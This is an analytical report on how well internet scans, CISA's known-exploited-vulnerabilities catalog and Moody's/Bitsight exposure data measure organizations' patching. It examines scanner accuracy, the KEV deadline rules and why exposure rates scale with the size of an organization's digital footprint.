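Many operating-system suppliers backport security fixes, repairing an old version of a program without changing its main version number. The machine then looks outdated from outside even if its owner installs every patch. OpenSSH on Ubuntu is a rare case where the banner also shows the supplier's patch level, so West and Moore could compare the two measures. Of the 4.8 million such servers in their August 2020 data, 80% were more than three years out of date by OpenSSH version alone, but about 80% were fully up to date by Ubuntu's patch level.

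West and Moore conclude that those owners apply patches immediately. A single snapshot cannot show that, because a server counts as current whether its owner installed the latest patch on the first day or six months later. In their weekly data, 40% to 80% of the servers lacked at least one available security patch at most times between 2015 and 2019, and the share fell to about 20% only when Ubuntu had issued few patches for a while. Nearly every server had at least one open CVE throughout, because 7 of the 27 flaws they studied, one of them disputed, never received a backport. However, the 27 flaws had severity scores from 1.9 to 8.5 out of 10, and many would not let an attacker in.

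Backporting also helps explain why two studies disagree about cloud servers. West and Moore found that servers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft got patches faster than the rest of the internet. Arakas and colleagues found that unsupported versions were about as common there as elsewhere, with 61% of PHP hosts on Amazon's largest network running one, compared with an average of 54%. Both findings can be true if cloud customers install the patches their operating system delivers but rarely upgrade to a new version of the program, which is what West and Moore observed for OpenSSH.

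### How reliable are vulnerability labels?

Search engines such as Shodan label machines with the CVEs they appear to have. In July and August 2024, Huang and colleagues tested those labels on 104,930 combinations of address and port that Shodan had recently marked as having at least one of 37 CVEs. They checked each one five times with Nuclei, an open-source tool that sends a test request for each flaw.

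Where Shodan had sent its own test requests, Nuclei confirmed more than 90% of its detections for 11 of 17 CVEs. However, for 10 of the 17, Nuclei found between 2 and 36 times as many vulnerable machines as Shodan had. Where Shodan had relied on banners, Nuclei contradicted more than 95% of its labels for 18 of 21 CVEs.

These figures compare two tools, neither of which is certain to be right. Nuclei can miss a flaw if, for example, the owner has moved the vulnerable page from its usual location. Huang and colleagues also stress that for two CVEs that Shodan checked with both methods, the two sets of machines did not overlap. They take this as Shodan's own evidence against its banner labels, but the sets would also not overlap if Shodan replaced an "unverified" label with a "verified" one after a successful test.

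A second experiment had known answers. The team put 43 test systems online, 19 of them vulnerable and 24 safe.

| | Shodan | Nuclei |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable systems correctly identified | 12 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Safe systems wrongly labelled vulnerable | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Share of "vulnerable" labels that were right | 86% | 100% |

The kinds of systems that were mislabelled could explain why one error rate is 14% and the other is above 95%. Both of Shodan's false alarms were safe systems that showed the same version number as a vulnerable one. The test contained only a few such systems, but they may be the majority on the internet. For instance, Apache version 2.4.49 has a flaw that attackers can use only if the owner has changed the default settings. If 1,000 servers show that version and 950 keep the defaults, a scanner that matches version numbers will label all 1,000 as vulnerable,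 and 950 of those labels will be wrong, an error rate of 95%.

This criticism affects the severity figures more than the totals for unsupported software. A banner is decent evidence that a server runs an old version, which is what the 6 million hosts have in common, but weak evidence that a particular flaw is open. The 523,301 unsupported Apache hosts that matched a critical CVE are therefore best read as an upper limit for that group, and Arakas and colleagues call them potentially vulnerable for this reason. Shadowserver's figures need similar care, since most of the assessments in its report on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers are based on the version observed (Shadowserver, *CRITICAL*, 2021).

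### What the scanners miss or count wrongly

Durumeric and colleagues, who work for Censys, checked its coverage against their own scan of a random 0.1% of all combinations of address and port. Censys already listed 98% of the services on the ten most popular ports and 97% on the top hundred, but 62% across all ports. They also looked up 10,000 random addresses in five search engines and checked whether the listed services were still online. The share still online was 92% for Censys, 68% for Shodan and between 10% and 49% for the other three. Censys has an obvious interest in this result, but the ranking is plausible because it matches how recently each engine had scanned the services it listed. This measure of accuracy covers only whether a service still existed, not whether a vulnerability label is right.

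Internet scans can greatly overcount devices. Shodan listed 216,000 devices using CODESYS, software for controlling industrial machinery, but Durumeric and colleagues could confirm only 2,600. Shodan identified CODESYS by searching one port for responses containing the words "operating" and "system", which hundreds of thousands of ordinary web servers also send.

Honeypots, machines that researchers set up to look vulnerable so that they can study attackers, also inflate the counts. Arakas and colleagues cite estimates that honeypots make up as much as 15–25% of exposed hosts, which would reduce their count from 6 million to 4.5 million at worst. That range comes from a study of industrial control systems, where honeypots may be unusually common. Huang and colleagues found only one address that Shodan had labeled a honeypot among 69,369 with flaws that Shodan had tested for, though good honeypots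 are hard to detect.

Scans miss some machines entirely. In June 2026, Shadowserver found only 19 vulnerable Sentry appliances but warned that the true number was probably higher, because many of these devices block scanners by default. Scanners also detect only the flaws they are programmed to identify. *How quickly do we patch?* (Kopriva, 2025) estimates that Shodan could identify 200 to 250 of the roughly 1,380 KEVs listed at the time. In September 2026, Shadowserver found more than 36,000 unpatched servers running Plex, a program for streaming home media. A search by CVE number would have missed these servers because nobody had assigned CVE numbers to the flaws.

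The count of vulnerable systems can fall because owners patch them or because they retire them. Kopriva followed Shodan's counts for 30 months and found that most declined slowly and then levelled off. The few sudden drops came from owners retiring old systems. For example, vulnerable Exchange servers disappeared in large numbers just after Microsoft ended support for the 2013 version.

Servers that reveal their versions may not be typical either. Most websites built with WordPress, a popular publishing program, hide at least one of the two relevant version numbers. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* covers about 316,500 sites that show both, and 30% of those had a current PHP patch. Owners who leave version numbers visible may also be more likely to neglect updates, in which case the share for all WordPress sites would be higher than 30%.

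### From addresses to organizations

None of these counts is a count of organizations. A single address at a hosting company can serve hundreds of small firms' websites, while one large firm can hold thousands of addresses. Cloud servers appear and disappear within hours, and many devices change address. Different counting methods can also give very different totals. In April 2026, one security company saw about 30,000 instances of ShareFile, a file-transfer product, while Shadowserver counted 784 unique addresses.

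Public registers list who holds each block of addresses, but the holder is often not the user. Bitsight's *php Global Footprint* assigns 89% of its PHP observations to the technology industry, 7% to telecommunications, 1.4% to finance and 0.3% to government. Bitsight notes that service providers are overrepresented because they own the infrastructure their customers use. A bakery's website therefore counts as a technology company's server. It may also be unclear whose maturity an old PHP version reflects, since the provider installs updates on some hosting plans and the customer does on others.

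Ratings companies combine registers, domain names and other records to list each firm's internet addresses. This works best for large firms with their own networks, but even those firms struggle to keep track of their systems. Durumeric and colleagues describe customers who use dozens of cloud providers, have hundreds of thousands of exposed machines and services, and find it hard to say which department owns what.

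With enough work, people can identify the owners of a few hundred exposed systems, but nobody could do that for 6 million hosts. In October 2024 Censys found control screens for the water systems of 268 US towns and cities that anyone on the internet could operate without a password. The US Environmental Protection Agency and state officials traced the utilities and got more than 97% of the screens taken offline, sometimes by visiting the site to explain the problem.

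### What no outside scan sees

Laptops, file servers and most printers sit behind a router or firewall and do not respond to connections from outside, so an outside scan cannot show how far an intruder could move once inside. It can find a login page but cannot show whether the administrator's password is for sale, and trying passwords would itself be a break-in. Outside scans also miss some flaws because testing for them could crash the machine. An organization may run such a test on its own machine, and an attacker does not care if the machine crashes, but a responsible researcher has to leave other people's systems working.

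Scans also can't show how well an organization monitors its systems or responds to intrusions. Suppose two companies expose the same outdated mail server software to the internet. One has staff who would notice an intruder within the hour, a network that isolates the server from everything else, and backups stored offline. The other has none of these. The scan records the same banner for both, although the first company is a much harder target.

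## What does the catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities measure?

A scan can find an unpatched flaw but cannot show whether attackers use it. The US catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) provides some of that information, which is why Verizon, Moody's and Edwards all measured how quickly organizations patched the flaws it lists. However, CISA built the catalog to tell federal agencies what to patch, and several of its rules make it an awkward measure for other organizations.

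### How CISA lists a flaw

CISA created the catalog in November 2021 through *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive that US federal civilian agencies must follow. The directive sets three conditions for listing a flaw: a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and a clear remedy, usually a patch from the vendor.

Most of the evidence of exploitation comes from security companies, researchers and other governments, and CISA's staff find some while investigating break-ins. CISA accepts a vendor's word that attackers are exploiting its product. When the evidence is a news report or an academic paper, staff check the original source and leave the flaw out of the catalog if they are not fully convinced.

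Edwards notes that a failed attempt to use a flaw counts as exploitation, but scanning for the flaw or publishing a demonstration does not. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) adds that the target may have been a honeypot. A listing is therefore good evidence that someone has tried to use a flaw, but not that any organization suffered a breach.

BOD 22-01 gave agencies two weeks to fix a KEV with a CVE number from 2021 or later and six months for an older one, unless CISA set a different date. An agency that could not apply the remedy had to take the machine off its network. CISA granted no waivers, but according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, it did not penalize agencies that missed a deadline.

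In practice, CISA kept changing the deadlines. By spring 2022 it was mostly allowing three weeks, even for a 2005 flaw in Hewlett Packard's network-management software. Edwards found that organizations fixed 40% of KEVs by CISA's deadline, but such a figure can rise or fall from year to year just because the deadlines changed.

### Four questions instead of one

On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced the directive with CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), citing the risk that AI would shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. Agencies now set deadlines using four variables:

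- **Asset exposure:** whether untrusted people can reach the machine over a public network.
- **KEV status:** whether the flaw is in the catalog.
- **Exploit automation:** whether attackers can reliably automate every step from finding targets to running the exploit.
- **Technical impact:** whether the exploit gives total or only partial control of the vulnerable software. Disclosing all the information on the system also counts as total.

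CISA publishes the last three answers for every CVE, and each agency works out which of its machines are exposed. The deadlines below come from *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws.

| Machine exposed? | Attack can be automated? | Control gained | Flaw not in catalog | Flaw in catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
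| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, with forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, with forensic check |

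"Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. The forensic check is included because a patch closes the flaw but does not remove an intruder who has already used it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes guidance for agencies to save evidence from the machine's memory before patching and to report their findings within 72 hours of the listing.

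CVE-2019-1068 is a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software that lets an attacker run code on the server. Suppose exploiting it gives total control but attackers cannot reliably automate the whole attack. Before CISA listed the flaw, an agency would have had 14 days to fix it on an internet-facing server and could have waited for the next upgrade on an internal one. Listing cuts the deadline to three days for the internet-facing server, which also needs a forensic check, and to 14 days for the internal one. If the agency moves the internet-facing server behind a firewall so that outsiders cannot reach it, that server's deadline returns to 14 days. If attackers could automate the whole attack, both servers would need fixing within three days.

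The catalog lists one due date for each flaw, even though the directive can set different deadlines for two machines with the same flaw. ComplianceHub (2026) reports that CISA set a deadline of three days for the SQL Server flaw and two weeks for a 2015 flaw that is useful only to an attacker who already has access to the machine.

Severity scores no longer determine the deadlines. In November, CISA listed five flaws in Mitel MiCollab, an office communications product. The Hacker News (2026) reports a severity score of only 5.3 out of 10 for one of them, yet its deadline was three days. Another MiCollab flaw, listed the same day, had a deadline of 14 days.

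Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines. CISA says the scheme should free up time for urgent work. When it analyzed one large agency, 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

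Both may be right, because the 1% is a share of all flaws and KEVs are rare among them. Three-day deadlines are already common among new KEVs. Of the ten flaws that CISA listed on 25 November, eight have three-day deadlines and two have 14-day deadlines, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*.

### A growing list

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* showed 1,422 entries in early October 2025, and 0dayNews, which copies CISA's data, counted 1,814 on 6 December 2026. The list almost never shrinks, because CISA removes a flaw only if the vendor's patch does more harm than the flaw would, and restores it once the vendor has corrected the patch.

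The catalog's growth complicates comparisons over time, because an organization's number of KEVs can rise when CISA lists a flaw that was already on its network. The catalog grew by just under 20% during 2025, according to the threat-intelligence company Cyble, so a longer list may account for some of the rise that Verizon found in the median organization's number of KEVs.

The catalog is now growing faster. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, up from 224 in the same period of 2025. Four-fifths of the increase came after July. The additions cover 123 vendors, up from 92, and KBY Technologies concludes that attackers are reaching further down the list of products. But more additions will naturally cover more vendors, and the average number of flaws per vendor rose only from 2.4 to 2.6. The extra additions could reflect more attacks, more published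 flaws or a change in how CISA works since the June directive.

Ten vendors account for 39% of this year's additions. Microsoft has 41 and Cisco has 22, up from seven. Cisco, Fortinet, Ivanti and Citrix, which make much of the equipment that connects company networks to the internet, together have 45 additions. That is 14% of the total, only slightly more than their 12% share in 2025 despite Cisco's increase.

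Windows had the most additions of any product, with 14, followed by the Linux kernel with nine. Flaws in operating systems often help an attacker who is already on a machine gain more control over it. Most of the flaws CISA added on 15 March 2022, for example, were of this kind. An organization's KEV count therefore combines flaws that could let an attacker in with flaws that are useful only to an attacker who already has access.

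The catalog also marks flaws that ransomware gangs are known to use. KBY Technologies found the mark on 8.6% of the 2026 additions and 12.9% of those from the same period of 2025. The decline may not be real, because CISA often learns of ransomware use after listing a flaw. 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log* shows that CISA added the mark to a 2024 flaw in November 2026. KBY Technologies counted both years' entries on the same day, so CISA had a year longer to mark the 2025 entries.

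### Are attackers still using the listed flaws?

Verizon checked the catalog against a research partner's data on exploitation activity. Of the 1,526 flaws listed in February 2026, 991 showed some activity over the previous 12 months. The other 535 may have been dormant, or the partner's data may have missed attacks on them.

A clustering algorithm sorted the 991 active flaws into four groups by how often attackers used them. Nearly half fell into a "persistent" group, whose flaws showed activity on 96% of days on average. About 80% of that group had CVE numbers from before 2024. So almost 400 of the flaws have been public for about two years or more, and attackers still try them nearly every day.

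Attackers have presumably already automated attacks on those flaws, so easier automation would add few attempts. It could matter more for flaws that attackers use only occasionally. Frequent attempts also don't mean that attacks succeed, because a program can keep trying an old exploit across the internet for years, long after most of the vulnerable machines are gone.

Verizon calls the catalog "a timestamp and not a timeline", because an entry records when CISA listed a flaw but not whether attacks on it later died down. The listing date can also mislead, because CISA says that adding a flaw does not mean it is seeing current attacks, and on 25 March 2022 it added flaws dating from 2005, 2009 and 2010.

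To supply the missing timeline, Verizon modelled how the chance of renewed exploitation changes with time. It used about 1.4 million daily observations of roughly 1,000 flaws over six years. Each observation included the time since the flaw's last known exploitation and whether attackers exploited it again within the next 30 days.

The chance of renewed exploitation fell to about half its starting value after 30 days without activity, a quarter after 90 days and an eighth after around nine months. The decline slowed over time, and flaws that had been quiet for months still came back fairly often. After about a year, the chance was roughly the same as for a flaw that attackers had never used.

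The curve could fall even if attackers stayed as interested in every flaw as before. Suppose they use some flaws about once a day and others about once a year, and neither rate ever changes. A flaw with a 90-day gap is almost certainly one of the second kind, so it is unlikely to be exploited again in the next month.

Either way, the model is useful for deciding what to patch. Verizon suggests that an unlisted flaw under recent attack may deserve attention before a listed one with no recent attacks. The cause matters more for predicting the effects of automation. Verizon's explanation is that attackers can develop and maintain only so many exploits at once, and it notes that AI tools could remove that limit. If so, attackers could start exploiting some dormant flaws again.

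*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) raises a related objection to the common practice of multiplying a flaw's predicted chance of exploitation by some factor if the flaw is in the catalog. The prediction concerns the future, but a listing records past exploitation, so the product has no clear meaning. Verizon's results suggest that the date of the latest attack would be a better input, but the catalog does not include it.

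### What the catalog leaves out

A good list of exploited flaws would include most of the flaws that attackers use and few that they don't. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) tested the catalog as it stood on 1 December 2022. About 53% of the listed flaws showed exploitation activity in the study's data, but the catalog included only 5.9% of all the flaws that showed activity. Metasploit, a free toolkit of ready-made exploits, did better on both measures, at about 60% and 14.9%. The catalog was much shorter then, so its coverage has probably improved.

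Other lists suggest that CISA's catalog still misses many exploited flaws. GCVE's *KEV Catalogs*, a page in a European vulnerability database, compared five catalogs and listed 2,518 flaws that appeared in at least one of them as of mid-February 2026. CISA's had about 1,500 at the time, so roughly 1,000 appeared only in the others. By August the page also included a list of 2,803 from the company Previdian and one of 1,307 that Shadowserver compiles from attacks on its honeypots. VulnCheck, a threat-intelligence company, keeps another broad list. Longer lists are not necessarily better, since their compilers may accept weaker evidence than CISA does.

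Some of the gaps follow from CISA's rules. A zero-day stays out of the catalog until there is a remedy, and flaws without a CVE number, like those in the 36,000 Plex servers that Shadowserver found, cannot appear at all. Edwards suspects that CISA also leaves out flaws in products that federal agencies are unlikely to use, such as the game Minecraft. If he is right, the catalog is less complete for homes and small businesses whose software differs from the government's.

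The catalog also omits every weakness that is not a software flaw, such as a guessable password, a badly configured cloud account or an employee with more access than the job requires, so an organization with no open KEVs can still be an easy target. In Verizon's latest data, 31% of breaches began when attackers exploited a flaw, while attackers used stolen or weak credentials at some point in 39%. Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged accounts, made a similar criticism of the new directive, telling SecurityWeek that it rates how badly a flaw affects one component but not whether that component gives an attacker a path to administrator privileges.

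Counts of open KEVs can understate the defenses of organizations that cannot patch. In *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) reviewed every catalog entry up to July 2025 for its relevance to operational technology, the computers that run factories, power stations and similar equipment. Most of the flaws could affect such systems, but only 13% of the entries included a vendor's workaround or other mitigation as an alternative to patching. Isolating a vulnerable controller from the rest of a plant's network makes the controller harder to attack, but a scanner that checks software versions will still report an open KEV.

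### Does listing a flaw speed up patching?

Organizations in Edwards' data fixed KEVs much faster than other flaws. The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others* cited this as evidence that the catalog has a "tangibly positive effect". But nearly 60% of the KEVs in Edwards' data were of critical severity, compared with 30% of the other flaws, and organizations tend to fix critical flaws faster anyway.

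| Severity | How much faster organizations fixed KEVs than other flaws |
|---|---|
| Critical | 2.6 times |
| High | 1.8 times |
| Medium | Almost no difference |

The gap was larger for more severe flaws, which suggests that much of it has causes other than the listing itself. If listing prompted staff to act, one might expect it to matter most for medium-severity flaws, whose scores give staff little other reason to hurry. Attackers favour flaws in popular products, and attacks on those products bring news coverage and urgent vendor advice, which could also prompt staff to act. However, some organizations may consult the catalog only to choose among their most severe flaws, which would produce the same pattern even if listing had a real effect. The overall gap was much smaller in Moody's more recent data.

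Comparing federal agencies with other organizations is more informative, because only the agencies had to meet CISA's deadlines. On average, agencies fixed 63% more KEVs on time, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organizations fixed 34.2%. Edwards compared the two groups on KEVs with the same severity and deadline, so CISA's choice of flaws is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

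The agencies may still have been faster to begin with. Comparing how quickly the same two groups fix unlisted flaws would help to settle this. If agencies were ahead by as much on those flaws, the directive would probably not be the cause of their lead. Agencies also had to report their progress to CISA, and private firms have no such duty, so even a real effect on agencies would be weak evidence about private firms.

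A better test for private firms would use flaws that CISA listed long after their patches came out. The batch listed on 25 March 2022 would work, because those flaws were already many years old and CISA did not need evidence of a new attack to list them. If firms fixed them faster in the weeks after that date than in the weeks before, the listing would be the most likely reason.

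## How unevenly is exposure spread across large organizations?

Moody's also counted how many of the roughly 9,500 organizations whose debt it rates had a KEV that Bitsight could detect from outside. It found that exposure was common but very uneven. Much of the unevenness may reflect how many machines each organization runs, so it is poor evidence of how well each one manages them.

### Most issuers had a visible KEV, and some had dozens

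| KEVs that Bitsight's scans found in 2025 | Share of issuers |
|---|---|
| At least one at some point in the year | About 60% |
| At least one visible for 45 days or more, in a typical month | Close to 40% |
| At least one visible for over a year, in a typical month | More than a quarter |
| At least one linked to ransomware and visible for over 45 days | Close to 10% |

The 45-day threshold is based on an estimate by Flashpoint, a security company, that attackers took an average of 44 days to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw in 2025. The 2020 average was 745 days, according to Moody's *AI is uncovering software bugs faster than firms can patch them* (2026). The threshold is lenient to defenders because Bitsight starts counting only when it first detects a flaw.

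Of the issuers with a KEV at least 45 days old, roughly two-thirds had one that was more than a year old. Bad timing cannot explain this. If organizations were exposed mostly because they were waiting for the next maintenance window to apply a patch, different organizations would be exposed at different times, and few would have the same flaw exposed for a year.

Among issuers with at least one KEV, the median had 10 vulnerability instances and a quarter had more than 34. Since 60% of issuers had at least one KEV, out of every 100 issuers, roughly 40 had no visible KEV, 30 had 1 to 10 instances, 15 had 11 to 34, and 15 had more than 34.

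### Equal care can produce very unequal exposure

The widest gap in the data is between issuers with large and small digital footprints. In a typical month, 78% of issuers in the top tenth by footprint had a KEV at least 45 days old, compared with 7.2% in the bottom tenth. Moody's measures footprint by counting the internet-facing machines and services that an issuer controls itself and that Bitsight rates as critical, based on their traffic and type of service.

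At first sight, the large organizations seem to be about eleven times worse. But a single old flaw is enough to put an organization among the 78%, so the calculation from the example of 1,000 firms applies again. If each of *n* machines independently has an old KEV with probability *p*, the chance of at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Solving for the number of machines gives n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p). If large and small organizations are equally careful, *p* is the same for both and cancels out of the ratio:

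n(large) / n(small) = ln(1 − 0.78) / ln(1 − 0.072) = 1.514 / 0.0747 ≈ 20

The whole gap between 7.2% and 78% could arise if the large organizations had about 20 times as many machines and took the same care of each one. For instance, if one machine in a thousand has an old KEV, an organization with about 75 machines has a 7.2% chance of having at least one, and an organization with about 1,500 machines has a 78% chance.

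Moody's ranks footprints by percentile and does not give the number of machines, but large footprints are probably well over 20 times the size of small ones. Some Censys customers have hundreds of thousands of exposed machines and services, while a small issuer may have only a few dozen. If large footprints were 1,000 times the size of small ones, large organizations would have about one-fiftieth the exposure rate per machine of small ones.

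That would not make them 50 times as careful, because machines in the same organization tend to be exposed together. If exposures were independent, an organization in the top tenth would average 1.5 exposed machines, and the median among those with any would be two. Yet the median among all affected issuers, most of which have smaller footprints, was 10 instances. One neglected server can have several KEVs, but each exposed machine would need about five to explain the difference. More likely, many exposures share a cause, such as an old template that staff copied to dozens of servers.

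The ratio of 20 is therefore best read as a ratio of separate chances to make a mistake. A thousand servers that one team builds from one template and patches on one schedule may amount to little more than one chance. An organization with 1,000 times as many machines could easily have only 20 times as many separately managed groups of machines, and the figures would then be consistent with equal care. More groups than that would suggest that large organizations are more careful, and fewer would suggest the opposite.

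The 78% is therefore weak evidence that large organizations are less mature. With 20 times as many chances to slip up, they would have to be about 20 times as reliable on each one to match the smallest issuers' 7.2%. The 78% does show that large organizations are more exposed. The rate per machine doesn't matter to an attacker who needs only one way in, and such an attacker will more often find a candidate at a large organization.

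The same reasoning helps explain why, among non-financial companies, footprint had a stronger relationship with exposure than annual revenue did. Revenue matters in the formula only if it comes with more machines. A mining company can earn billions with a few public servers, while a technology firm with much less revenue may run thousands. However, part of the difference may come from Moody's use of Bitsight data for both footprints and KEVs. If Bitsight overlooks a subsidiary, both its machines and its flaws are missing from the data, which strengthens the correlation between footprint and exposure but not the one between revenue and exposure.

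A larger footprint also compounds the effect of poor patching. The expected number of exposed machines is *n* × *p*, so an organization with three times the machines and three times the rate of neglect can expect nine times the exposures. Moody's warned in an October 2026 report that companies with weak patching will fall further behind, "especially if they have large digital networks" (quoted in TechTarget's *AI will drive up credit cost of weak cyberdefenses, says Moody's*, 2026).

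### Which sectors and regions stand out?

Educational institutions were the most exposed sector, followed by telecommunications, media and entertainment, and technology hardware. In all four, more than 60% of issuers had an old KEV in a typical month. The share was below a third in oil and gas, utilities, real estate, banking, and regional and local government in advanced economies.

Under the formula, a small difference in footprint would be enough to produce these seemingly large gaps. The last column below gives the number of machines each group would need, relative to the smallest issuers, to produce its gap if everyone took equal care and exposures were independent.

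| Group of issuers | Share with a KEV at least 45 days old | Machines needed at equal care |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest tenth by footprint | 7.2% | 1 |
| Least exposed sectors | Below 33% | Below 5.4 |
| Japanese financial institutions | 41% | 7 |
| Most exposed sectors | Above 60% | Above 12 |
| Largest tenth by footprint | 78% | 20 |
| Japanese non-financial companies | 85% | 25 |

The gap between 33% and 60% could arise if universities had only 2.3 times as many machines as property companies, which they may well have. Some of those machines may not be the university's responsibility. Moody's excludes data that clearly belong to customers, students or other outside users, but finds them hard to separate from the organization's own data at educational institutions.

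Moody's reports that industry still makes a considerable difference among issuers with comparable footprints. But its published comparison of large issuers is by region and by financial versus non-financial status, so it does not show how much of the gap between universities and utilities would remain if their footprints were comparable.

Patching speed offers a second clue, because Moody's found no clear relationship between speed and footprint. Education and telecommunications were highly exposed and also patched more slowly than average, so size is unlikely to be their only problem. Banks did well on both measures. A high share of software issuers were exposed, but their median repair time was among the shortest, as one would expect of diligent organizations with many machines.

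Regional differences are easier to separate from size. More than half of issuers in Japan and Korea had an old KEV in a typical month, mainly because of non-financial companies. About a third of financial institutions had one in North America, the United Kingdom and the advanced economies of the European Union and its neighbours. Australia and New Zealand had the lowest exposure among both financial and non-financial issuers.

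Japan's high exposure and Australia's low exposure both persisted when Moody's compared only the fifth of issuers with the largest footprints. This control is coarse, since one issuer in that fifth may have a hundred times as many machines as another. But the Japanese figures are hard to attribute to size. The average non-financial company in Japan had an 85% chance of having an old KEV, which was higher than the chance for an issuer in the global top tenth by footprint. For size alone to explain that, Japanese companies would typically need even more machines than that top tenth.

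Moody's suggests that many Japanese companies modernize slowly and still depend on old systems, while the country's banks face formal security expectations from their regulator. It attributes Australia's results to close coordination among regulators and a centralized national response to incidents. These explanations are plausible, but Moody's did not test them.

The choice of software could also affect measured exposure. Edwards found that some KEVs were ten times as likely to appear in certain industries or countries. A 2012 flaw in PHP, for example, was unusually common in education. Bitsight can detect only some KEVs, so a country that favours products with detectable flaws will look worse than one that favours other products.

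A country's exposure also doesn't reliably indicate how quickly its organizations patch. In Edwards' data, German organizations were more likely than average to have a KEV, but they fixed KEVs faster than organizations anywhere else in Europe. British organizations had relatively low exposure but were relatively slow to fix KEVs.

### What do other datasets find?

Rated issuers are mostly large, because small businesses rarely sell bonds. Edwards' sample of about 1.4 million organizations is much broader, and only 35.3% had a visible KEV in 2023. The share rose with the number of employees, to 85% among organizations with 50,000 or more. Different KEVs were spread as unevenly across organizations as instances were in Moody's data. Among organizations with at least one KEV, about two-thirds had more than one, a quarter had more than five and about a tenth had more than ten.

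The samples behind the 35% in 2023 and the 60% in 2025 differ, and Bitsight's scanner improved, so the increase doesn't show that organizations became more careless. The scanner could detect 195 KEVs at the time of Edwards' study and about 35% of the catalog, or some 525 KEVs, by February 2026. If every KEV were equally common, 2.7 times as many detectable KEVs would raise the 35% to 1 − (1 − 0.353)^2.7, or 69%, even if no organization changed. The real effect was probably smaller, because the KEVs that Bitsight added later may be rarer.

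Because of the limited coverage, Moody's 60% is probably an underestimate of how many issuers had a KEV anywhere on their networks. It may still overestimate how many an attacker could have entered through one, since scanners can mislabel patched machines and owners can block an attack without installing the patch. Apache's web server was one of the most common sources of KEVs in Edwards' data, and its version number alone is a poor guide to whether a flaw is open.

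Datadog (2026), which sells software for monitoring cloud applications, reports an even higher figure using data from inside organizations. It found that 87% had at least one known exploitable vulnerability in the services they run. Like the previous figure, this counts organizations with one or more vulnerabilities, but "exploitable" is a broader category than KEV. Because nearly nine in ten organizations meet this criterion, it does little to distinguish easy targets from the rest.

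Researchers can use surveys to ask whether an organization left a flaw open on purpose, which scans cannot detect. *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched* (Poireault, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 1,300 security leaders, commissioned by the software-security company Chainguard. At companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 66% of respondents said they knowingly left high-severity or critical flaws unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies with revenue under $250 million.

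"At least sometimes" raises the same problem as "at least one". By the same formula, a company with 3.4 times as many occasions to skip a patch would move from 27% to 66%, even if it were no more willing to skip one each time. A company also has to find a flaw before it can knowingly leave it open, so companies that never look for flaws appear better on this measure.

The reasons respondents gave are harder to explain by size alone. Among the larger companies, 48% said patching was too disruptive and 46% said revenue-generating work took priority. The smaller companies' main complaint was limited capacity, with 59% citing problems such as difficulty testing patches. More staff might therefore help the smaller companies, while many of the larger ones would first have to accept more downtime. Even the smaller companies were fairly large, since the survey required at least 500 employees in most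 countries and at least 250 in the rest.

### Do exposed organizations suffer more incidents?

If visible flaws matter to attackers, exposed organizations should have more incidents later. Moody's compared the share of issuers in each sector that had an old KEV in February 2024 with the share that had at least one cyber incident in the following two years. More exposed sectors had more incidents on average. The same pattern held across regions, and Japan and Korea had the most incidents.

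The exposure came before the incidents, so the incidents cannot have caused it. But a sector full of large networks will have more unpatched servers and also more employees to deceive, more passwords to steal and more data worth taking. Its incident rate would be high even if no attacker used a KEV. The comparison also uses sector averages, so it does not show that the exposed issuers within a sector were the ones attacked. Moody's describes the link only as a correlation.

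Insurance claims make it possible to compare individual companies. Bitsight and its competitors sell security ratings, which score an organization's security based on what outsiders can observe. Insurers use them to judge applicants whose networks they cannot inspect. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (October 2022) matched Bitsight's ratings to 12,000 organizations that had bought cyber insurance through the broker. It tested whether an organization's rating at the start of a year was related to whether it notified its insurer of an attack that year.

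| Bitsight rating at the start of the year | Likelihood of an incident, relative to the best-rated group |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

The ratings are clearly informative, but most organizations with bad ratings still had no incident in a given year. The study covered almost 16,000 company-years and found an overall incident rate of 2.35%, counting insurance claims and notifications as incidents. The best-rated group's rate can't have been higher than that average, and the worst-rated group's rate was 4.8 times the best-rated group's, so at most about 11% of companies in the worst group had an incident in a given year.

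Of the measures in the rating, "patching cadence" was the most strongly correlated with incidents. Moody's found no clear relationship between average patching speed and breaches, but the two results may not conflict. Bitsight's measure combines how quickly an organization patches with how many of its systems have important flaws, and the number of flawed systems may account for the correlation. Moody's also compared whole sectors, which hides differences between companies in the same sector.

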